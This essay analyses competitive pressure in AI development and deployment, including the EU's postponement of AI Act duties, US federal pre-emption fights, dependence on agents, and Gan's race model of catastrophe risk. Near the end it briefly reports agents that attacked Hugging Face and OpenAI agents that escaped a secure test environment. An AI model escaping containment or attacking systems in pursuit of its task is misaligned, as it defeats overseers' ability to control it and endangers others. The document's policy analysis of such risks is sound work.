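The experiment shows that people will often take a serious risk to get ahead of a rival, at least when the stakes are a few pounds. It doesn't show that competition caused this, because nobody played without a rival for comparison. It also doesn't test whether people ignore harm to others, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

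### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did.

The effect of falling behind depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very tolerant of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Adding competitors didn't have a consistent effect either.

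Some models may have understood the race too poorly for their choices to be informative. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better, but these results are still poor evidence about how companies behave. They are more relevant to firms that let agents make competitive decisions, because such a firm could change how hard its agent races by changing the model or a sentence in the prompt.

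### Developers and deployers

Armstrong et al. and Fudenberg and Koh write about developers, which compete to build more capable models. Most firms that use AI agents are deployers. A bank that gives its customers an agent doesn't make the most advanced model more capable or create a risk of extinction that it shares with its rivals. Evidence that developers are racing therefore doesn't establish that deployers are racing too.

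The model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) fits deployers better. In it, firms replace workers with AI, and each firm keeps all the wages it saves. But the dismissed workers are also customers, and the loss from their reduced spending is shared by all the firms in the market.

Suppose a worker costs €100 and the AI that replaces her costs €30, so the firm saves €70. She recovers 30% of her lost income elsewhere and used to spend half of her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses €35 in sales. A firm with *N* − 1 similar competitors loses only €35/*N* of this. Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI to a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to €100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost uses up its remaining saving:

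| Firms in the market | Sales each firm loses per job it automates | Share of jobs automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €35 | 35% |
| 2 | €17.50 | 52.5% |
| 10 | €3.50 | 66.5% |
| Very many | Almost nothing | 70% |

With ten firms, automation raises each firm's profit by about €1.20 per original job, but it would raise it by about €6.10 if they all stopped at 35% of jobs. Unlike the developers between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, these firms can't sustain restraint by watching each other. Each does best by automating 66.5% of its jobs whatever the others do, so seeing a rival hold back doesn't change its decision.

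The size of the effect depends heavily on the share of income that workers spend on their own industry's products. A share of one half is far too high for banking. If former bank employees spent 1% of their income on banking, the industry would lose only €0.70 in sales per job, and the excess automation would be less than one percentage point. The argument is therefore much stronger for the whole economy, where workers' wages pay for most of what firms sell, than for any single industry.

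In other models, deployers hurry for different reasons. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) considers investment firms that use AI to find profitable trades. Each firm ignores that its trades make similar trades less profitable for others and the market more fragile. A firm that stops upgrading falls behind, so all the firms invest too much. In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), people lose pay or status if they produce less than average. When everyone adopts AI to avoid this, the average rises and nobody gains an advantage, but nobody can stop without risking pay or status. Levy Yeyati's retraining queue, in which early automation makes other displaced workers wait longer, has a similar structure.

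### How fast deployers actually move

These results are all theoretical, and large firms have adopted AI more slowly than they might suggest. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how far each firm had adopted AI, based on its annual reports to investors. In 2025, 11% of these large American companies had integrated AI deeply and another 10% used it to produce goods or services, for a combined 21%, up from 5% in 2022. Technology firms accounted for about two thirds of the deep integration, and 18% of all the companies reported no use of AI.

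Profit margins also followed a J-curve, dipping at intermediate levels of AI adoption and rising at the highest. Yu and colleagues found no link between adoption and revenue per employee. These are correlations, so AI may not have caused the dip or the rise. But if it did, a firm that moves early pays to reorganise before it sees much benefit, and a rival that waits can learn from the early mover's mistakes. Yu and colleagues also suggest that firms wait because models aren't yet accurate enough for whole business processes, and because an error can spread to suppliers and customers.

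This casts doubt on the premise that faster firms gain, at least for deployers outside the technology industry. However, annual reports describe AI in general rather than agents, and those for 2025 miss the rapid growth in agent use during 2026. A few firms could also be racing even if the average firm is slow. Still, a claim that banks or retailers are racing to deploy agents needs evidence about those firms, because the behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic is a poor substitute.

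### When the deployer pays for its own mistakes

Deployers may also bear more of the harm than the argument assumes. If a bank's agent arranges a bad loan, the customer can complain, sue or move to another bank. Refunds and lawsuits shift other people's losses to the bank. If they shifted every loss, the bank would have no reason to take risks at other people's expense.

Deployers do sometimes pay when their use of AI goes wrong. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) classifies the responses reported in 6,893 entries from three databases of AI incidents. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and two lawyers and their firm were fined for submitting a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The paper also records 288 cases of denial or avoidance, in which those responsible rejected blame,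 refused to act or failed to respond.

These records show that payment happens but not how much of the harm it covers. The databases rely on news reports and count a lawsuit as a response even if the victim loses. Many small losses never lead to a claim. If an agent costs 1,000 customers €300 each and the bank refunds only the 200 who complain, it repays €60,000 of a €300,000 loss.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides a more systematic test by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so if a type of harm regularly costs companies money, it should appear in their filings.

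The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security faults, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

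The share of incidents missing from the filings also rose with the number of people harmed, from 41% when the victims were individuals or organisations to 53% for groups and 78% for society as a whole. This fits the idea that companies bear more of the cost when an identifiable person can make a claim against them.

But disclosure is an imperfect measure of cost. Amazon had rarely disclosed the relevant risk before its AI systems injured workers or failed users. A single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company that large, even if the company pays for all of it. Companies that only deployed a system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for those that only provided one. Deployers may pay less often, or they may cover AI under general warnings about faulty products.

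Companies' exposure can also change. Before 2024, filings missed 85% of incidents involving discrimination or toxic content that affected whole groups, but since then they have missed 3%. Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell whether new laws, the release of ChatGPT or something else caused the change, but it suggests that harms to the public can become risks to the company.

The objection therefore works fairly well for a bad car loan, because the customer knows who arranged it and can show what she lost. It works poorly for a bank run that thousands of agents cause together, since nobody could easily say which bank's agent was responsible for which depositor's loss.

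Even a deployer that pays for all its mistakes can have a reason to hurry, because some of its gain comes from rivals. Suppose a bank can earn an extra €5 million by launching its agent six months early, of which €4 million is profit on customers who leave other banks. Launching early will also cause €3 million of errors, which the bank will refund in full. The bank comes out €2 million ahead, so it launches early. But the banks as a group gain only €1 million and pay €3 million, so together they would have chosen to wait. Waiting would also have been better for society, unless customers gain more than €2 million from having the agent sooner.

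## How rules weaken when adoption outruns them

If all the banks would gain by waiting, a government could make them wait. The argument that competition defeats limits therefore also rests on its other two premises, that rules arrive later than adoption and that adoption creates a dependence that makes rules harder to impose. Both are partly true, but rules also weaken for reasons that have little to do with competition.

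### Five ways to weaken a limit

A limit can lose much of its effect without anyone repealing it:

- Postponement: legislators keep the rule but move its starting date.
- Narrowing: they change a definition so that the rule covers fewer systems.
- Thin enforcement: the rule applies, but the authority lacks the staff or information to act on it.
- Relocation: firms move the activity to a place with laxer rules, or persuade a government to relax its rules by threatening to move.
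- Dependence: so many people rely on a system that nobody believes a threat to withdraw it.

A regulator can be right to loosen a limit, but only if it does so because it has learned that the danger is smaller. An adaptive speed limit, for example, is supposed to rise as evidence of safety comes in.

### How late rules arrive

The governance lag is the time between a practice spreading and an enforceable rule applying to it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 at the earliest, five years after ChatGPT.

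Delaying a rule matters more when use is growing quickly. If the number of people using agents doubles every six months, a rule postponed by 16 months takes effect when there are more than six times as many users as on the original date. OpenAI's Codex grew faster than that in the first half of 2026, although few products will keep up such a pace.

Rules that apply to activities can cover AI agents without any lag. The UK's payment rules, for example, date from 2017 and don't depend on what kind of software moves the money, so a company that wanted to move British customers' money with an agent needed authorisation from the first day. Rules arrive late mostly when they are written specifically for AI. Older laws may fit agents badly, but they already have regulators and penalties.

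### How the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's postponement is the best-documented case of a limit on AI weakening before it took effect:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by use, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

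Poland suggested pausing the AI Act's implementation at a meeting of EU ministers in June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Large American technology companies had done most of the lobbying against the Act until then. In July the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, the AI developer Mistral and other European firms joined them and asked for a two-year pause, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* quotes their complaint that the rules threatened firms' ability to deploy AI "at the scale required by global competition".

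Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission initially refused a general delay. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), signed by more than 40 organisations including Amnesty International and the consumer group BEUC, then urged the Commission to maintain its refusal.

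Four months later the Commission changed its position. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal published on 19 November, tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards and other support. The dates in the table were the latest start dates, and the duties could have started earlier if the standards had been ready.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, dropped this link and fixed the dates. Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council gave final approval on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and was due to take effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The first high-risk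 duties would have applied less than a week after it took effect.

The executives got part of what they wanted. They had asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models too, but those duties started on time in August 2025.

### The reasons for the delay

The official reasons for the delay are practical. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the Act, so starting on time would have raised costs more than was justified.

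Standards matter because the Act's requirements are vague. A bank must give its credit-scoring system an "appropriate level" of accuracy, for example. If an official standard explains how to measure accuracy and the bank follows it, authorities presume that the bank complies. Without a standard, the bank must decide what is appropriate and may find out years later that the authorities disagree.

The EU has postponed rules for this kind of reason even where no AI race was involved. In 2023 it gave makers of some medical devices more than four and a half extra years to meet new safety rules, mainly because too few approved bodies were available to certify the devices and hospitals might have faced shortages.

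But competition also influenced the delay. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The law belongs to a series of ten packages that also cut rules on farming, defence, chemicals and company sustainability. This suggests a general worry about Europe's economy, which is different from two AI developers racing each other.

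The executives' complaint was also about competition between economies. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a European bank and an American one face the same duties when they score European borrowers. A European manufacturer could still fall behind an American rival if the rules stop it from using AI in its own factories. The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save businesses and authorities between €297 million and €433 million, which is tiny in an EU economy of roughly €18 trillion. If the Act seriously threatened competitiveness, it would have to be through uncertainty or abandoned projects, which this estimate may not capture.

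The two explanations overlap if companies delayed the standards. In a letter, 5Rights Foundation and other organisations argued that industry was mainly responsible for the delay, because companies are heavily involved in writing the standards. The letter doesn't prove this, and writing measurable rules for AI would have been slow anyway. The Commission did no formal impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, which makes it harder to judge how much each cause contributed.

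### What else the EU changed

The EU also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Although late standards can explain a later date, they can't explain this change. Software now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for convenience, automation or efficiency has none. The European Parliament and Council said the old wording was unclear and too broad, which may be true, but the new wording gives providers more influence over their own classification because they decide what a system is for.

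The change for machinery went further, because most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into separate machinery rules by August 2028. The level of protection will stay the same if the Commission does this properly, but if the rules are late, legislators will face the same argument for another delay.

The Commission had proposed that providers who decide their system falls outside the high-risk class should no longer have to register it, but Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty in a simpler form. They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. Public anger over the chatbot Grok apparently outweighed any worry about competitiveness in that case.

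Enforcement could still be understaffed. The law gives the Commission's AI Office more work, including supervising many agents whose developer also built the underlying model. The Commission estimated that the new tasks in its proposal would need 53 full-time staff, and planned to move 15 of them from other jobs. The final law calls for "adequate" resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

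### Federal pre-emption and American state laws

In the United States, the main dispute is whether the states or the federal government may set the limits. States have passed most of the AI laws, and the federal government has tried to override them, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting similar language again by November.

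President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, starts from the aim of American "dominance" in AI. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

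An executive order can't repeal a state law. The president can sue the state or withhold some federal money, but overriding state law normally takes an act of Congress or an agency using power Congress gave it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to do this.

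By then Colorado had replaced its law. The state had already postponed the original from February to June 2026, and xAI and the Justice Department had sued to block it. On 14 May, before any court ruled, the governor signed a new version based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the new version drops many of the original safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and local businesses had opposed it from the start.

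Other states have so far kept passing limits on AI despite federal pressure. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after Trump's warning, that states were increasingly regulating AI. California's law on dismissals followed in September.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's duties for developers of the most capable models, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent checks. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far,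 but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

The same representatives' FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate deployers, so California's rule on dismissals should survive. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), the bill would also allow federal orders against models that pose an imminent risk of catastrophe, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No state law mentioned here includes such a power.

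Whether pre-emption weakens a limit therefore depends on what replaces the state laws. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may set a higher minimum. On 19 November, Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act work the same way, leaving stricter state laws in force. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another, for example if it requires reports within a day but covers fewer kinds of incident.

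Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws. A developer may have to prepare several reports on one incident because each state defines incidents differently, and this costs money without making anyone safer. A single federal rule would solve the problem. But the same complaint is also an argument for overriding state laws without replacing them, which would mostly benefit companies that want no rules.

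By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law that generally overrides state AI laws, and no court had ruled decisively on the executive branch's legal theories. Democrats will hold both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this could bring a federal standard without ending the mix of state laws.

### Moving to a laxer jurisdiction

Firms sometimes move when a place restricts them. In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of the company's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the governor suspended Uber's tests.

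California kept its rule, and Uber's move shifted the danger to Arizona, which tightened its own rule only after someone died. The move would have weakened California's rule only if the state had relaxed it to get Uber back.

Software is easier to move than cars, but a company that moves its software still has customers in the same place. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". She argues that it requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, and customers who can't easily leave. It also has to be cheaper for a company to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to sell different versions. The EU has about 450 million people, and a bank that wants to lend to them can't escape the AI Act by moving its computers.

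The last condition is the doubtful one for agents. A developer could make its agent ask for approval before signing a contract in Europe but not elsewhere, perhaps by changing one setting. Building a separate model for Europe is much harder, so limits on how developers train and test models should spread more widely than limits on what agents may do. Companies can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, citing unpredictable regulation. That left Europeans with fewer products and gave European companies another reason to lobby for looser rules.

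Even a local order can have wider effects when a company fears for its reputation, which may be why Waymo also paused its freeway rides outside California.

### Depending on the agent

Suppose a fault in a bank's loan agent costs borrowers €6 million a year and will take a year to repair. At first the bank has its loan officers and could return to them for €1 million, so a regulator should order it to withdraw the agent. Three years later the officers have gone, and withdrawing the agent would stop new loans for months and cost the bank and its customers €20 million. The bank knows that the regulator would now do less damage by leaving the faulty agent in use.

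Dependence on AI agents can start before the agents work well. If young people expect agents to arrange loans in future, fewer will train as loan officers, and banks will spend less on teaching them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". It makes the switch to AI more likely because fewer people can do the work.

The EU's new law may encourage something similar. If a company lawfully sells or starts using one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep supplying the same system without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A developer that launches in November 2027 could therefore save a lot compared with one that launches in January 2028. The exemption is less useful for agents than for lifts, because developers keep replacing the models that agents run on. But if replacing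 a model counts as a significant change, the exemption gives developers a reason to keep an old and less safe one.

Governments can still impose some kinds of rules on systems that people depend on, and they regulate banks and electricity companies heavily. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments couldn't let the largest banks fail, but they did force them to hold more capital. Dependence mainly takes away an authority's credible threat to switch a system off. The authority can preserve that threat by requiring an alternative in advance. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to prepare exit plans for outside technology that supports critical functions.

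### The argument that limits are stopgaps

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions will lose much of their reason to look after people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Some governments funded by oil revenue already give their citizens less say because they depend less on taxes.

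The obvious response is to limit AI's influence, for instance by requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI may own, or taxing the revenue it generates. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Limits often give up something valuable.
2. The more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them.
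3. Countries that accept limits may lose economic power to countries that don't.
4. Limits therefore depend on international coordination, while the pressure against it keeps growing.

The claim about lost value is true of many limits, and the loss can grow as agents improve. The hypothetical bank with 40 agents needed 40 people to review every decision, and it would need 400 if its agents became ten times as fast. But some limits add value. A freeze that stops a market crash benefits most traders, and two developers facing a high enough hazard earn more if both hold back. In those cases the problem is getting everyone to join, and the limit doesn't become less valuable as the technology improves.

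How much people cheat depends on how easily they can hide it, as well as on how much they stand to gain. High income taxes give people a strong reason to hide earnings. Yet in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, a study of Danish tax audits, Kleven and colleagues (2011) found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had reported to the authorities, but a good deal on income that taxpayers had reported themselves. By analogy, a cap on agents' payments should hold up fairly well because the bank sees every payment, while a duty to review decisions carefully should hold up badly because only the firm knows how long its reviewers spent.

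The risk of losing ground to other countries is a serious objection to limits on developing powerful models or on military AI. It is a weak objection to asking a customer to confirm her own car loan, since skipping that step would do little to make a country more powerful. Economies also differ in how much they would lose from a given limit, and the figures above suggest that governments sometimes weaken rules to avoid quite small losses.

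The argument for coordination applies only to limits that are both expensive and easy to escape by moving abroad. For those limits it seems strong, and a single country probably can't maintain them forever on its own.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the usual checks may stop working. People might ask the state to protect them from companies, but companies can use the money they make from AI to influence the state, as the tobacco industry used its profits to influence health policy. If the state instead taxes AI and supports everyone, this protects people economically but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

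Current politics offers only limited evidence on this. Companies helped to delay the EU's rules, but American states kept passing AI laws against the wishes of the president and much of the industry, and the moratorium won only one vote in the Senate. People still have votes, jobs and money that politicians need, so we can't infer from these events what would happen if they didn't. The conclusion also depends on a forecast that AI will replace people in nearly every role. If AI replaces them in only some roles, institutions will still need people in the others.

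An adaptive speed limit is temporary by design, but it still works if people learn enough before it ends.

### Slow adoption where the stakes are high

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, dispute the forecast itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. New methods can arrive in months, but organisations take much longer to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it.

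Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, since firms there must satisfy regulators, insurers and their own staff. One of their examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases in an outside test. Failures like this make hospitals more careful. If they are right, regulators have more time than the speed of new models suggests.

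The evidence on large American companies partly supports them, since only about a fifth had put AI to serious use by 2025. But they wrote before agents spread widely, and official adoption may be a poor guide to actual use. A hospital can take years to approve a diagnostic system while its doctors ask a chatbot the same questions on their phones. A bank customer can give a general-purpose agent access to her accounts without waiting for her bank to offer one. Slow adoption by institutions gives regulators no extra time to deal with these uses.

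Time also helps only if regulators use it. The EU had two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the first date for high-risk duties, and the standards still weren't ready.

### Firms that want rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists now call regulatory capture. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake usually lobbies harder than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost ten agent developers €5 million each and save 20 million customers €5 each. Society would gain €50 million overall, but each developer would have a million times as much money at stake as each customer, and therefore much more reason to lobby.

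The same logic can also preserve a rule. Rules with high fixed costs burden small firms more, and a firm that has already paid to comply may not want newcomers to enter without the same expense. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to follow stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted, partly because they preferred predictable rules. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models. Critics suspected he wanted to keep out competitors, though a company can also want licensing because it thinks its rivals are dangerous.

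This is an exception to the claim that competition defeats limits, but it offers limited reassurance. Established firms have a reason to defend a licence that is expensive to get, whether or not it prevents harm, but much less reason to defend a cap on their own growth. The EU case also fits Stigler's theory poorly, because large companies there asked for a delay instead of defending a barrier against smaller ones. Mistral, a newer company, also asked for the delay.

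### Regulators that use AI

Regulators could reduce the lag by using AI themselves, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans to do. They could start with checking records. The bank with 40 agents makes 9,600 consequential decisions in an eight-hour day, and reviewing them all at two minutes each takes 320 hours. Suppose about ten are harmful, and screening software flags eight of those along with 2% of the harmless ones. An inspector then has about 200 cases to read, which takes less than seven hours. She finds the eight harmful ones if she judges every case correctly.

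Financial regulators already use software to search trading records for manipulation. This is a large improvement, and it makes delays harder to blame on a lack of staff. But software can't search records that a bank doesn't have to keep or hand over, so regulators still need the legal power to demand them.

If the regulator's software runs on the same model as the bank's agent, it may miss the same mistakes. The regulator would also depend on a developer it might have to fine, and suspending that developer's model could shut down the regulator's own inspections. A regulator can reduce these risks by using a second model from another company and having people check a random sample of the decisions the software didn't flag.

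## Remedies that change the incentive to hurry

Better inspections help a regulator catch firms that break a limit, but the firms still gain from breaking it. A remedy that removes that gain should last longer. One question for each remedy is therefore whether a firm still gains by going faster than its rivals.

Liability can't stop a bank from launching its agent six months early if it would still gain €2 million after refunding every mistake, because the bank already pays for all the harm it causes. A fee of more than €2 million for launching early would stop it, as would a common launch date for all banks. Paying the bank more than €2 million to wait would also work, but taxpayers would have to fund it.

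Firms hurry partly to take business from rivals and partly because other people bear some of the harm that results. Some remedies remove only one of these reasons.

### Gan's model of a race between three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies both reasons. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do machine-learning engineering by itself and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers.

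A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers wipes out all of them. But they compete for commercial leadership, which makes up half of their combined value. Finishing one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other raises a developer's chance of winning it from one third to 55%.

Suppose all three put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and one of them considers taking a month longer. This would change the value of its stake in three ways:

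- It gains about 2.8%, because an extra month of safety learning makes a catastrophe less likely.
- It loses 0.25%, because its profits arrive later.
- It loses 2.5%, because its chance of winning the prize falls.

The gain and the losses cancel out, so it doesn't slow down. If all three took a month longer, each would gain about 8.3% from the lower danger and lose only 0.25%, because nobody's chance of winning would change. They would therefore choose to slow down much further.

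In symbols, let *V* be the amount by which a month's delay reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period. With *N* developers, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share π of total value, and κ for how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, racing developers stop slowing down when

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they stop when *V* = *r*. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at 50%, so the racing condition is about 8.3% and the common one is 0.25%. The results are as follows:

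| What the developers face | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A prize that doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Total computing power in the model doubles every six months, so by month 69 it has grown nearly 2,900-fold, and the common rule is therefore not the complete halt it may look like. If the rule also raised the safety share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

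Removing either reason to hurry closes much of the gap between racing and the common rule, because the two reasons multiply each other. A developer that bears only a third of the danger it adds gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance of winning. Averaged over the two orders in which the reasons can be removed, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap.

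### How the results move with the assumptions

These figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend 50% on capability research, and then picks the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore shows what would follow if real developers were racing, but it can't show that they are.

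| Changed assumption | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% |
| Danger at full speed is 25% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Two developers | 53% | 5.8% |
| Four or five developers | 81% | 5.8% |
| The prize is a quarter of total value | 49% | 5.8% |
| Safety research is 25% more productive | 66% | 4.9% |

The common rule is always safer, but the benefit ranges from about 21 to 75 percentage points. If the danger at full speed is 25%, the prize also accounts for less of the gap, 44% on average.

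If the danger is below about 12%, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%. Those researchers weren't asked about a full-speed takeoff, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but somebody who thinks the danger is that low can't use Gan's main results. The results also depend on safety research making later models safer. Otherwise, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and development wouldn't slow down either in a race or under a common rule.

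### When one developer slows down alone

In Gan's baseline, if one developer adopts the common rule's pace and the other two respond as they like, those two cut capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a binding common rule would achieve. The other two are still creating danger, and the developer that adopted the pace has almost no chance of winning the prize.

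*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement is evidence of what employees believe about rival companies, but it doesn't show what those companies would do.

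A company gives up less by acting alone on something other than speed. Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for slower development, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, which gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. This makes Anthropic easier to trust, but it doesn't commit the company to a slower pace. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, requires rivals to cooperate. The third is coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

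Amodei gave two reasons for the change of course. Since about the summer, AI has increasingly helped build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their task in a way that could be catastrophic in more capable systems. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

### Pacts between rivals and antitrust law

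OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions.

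The plaintiffs object to private agreement between companies, not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI appears to have slowed down by itself about a week later. Fortune reported that it said it was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. The plaintiffs also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They will have to prove that a private agreement existed, and three executives publicly supporting a rival's essay is fairly weak evidence of that.

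Courts have reason to be suspicious when rivals cite safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

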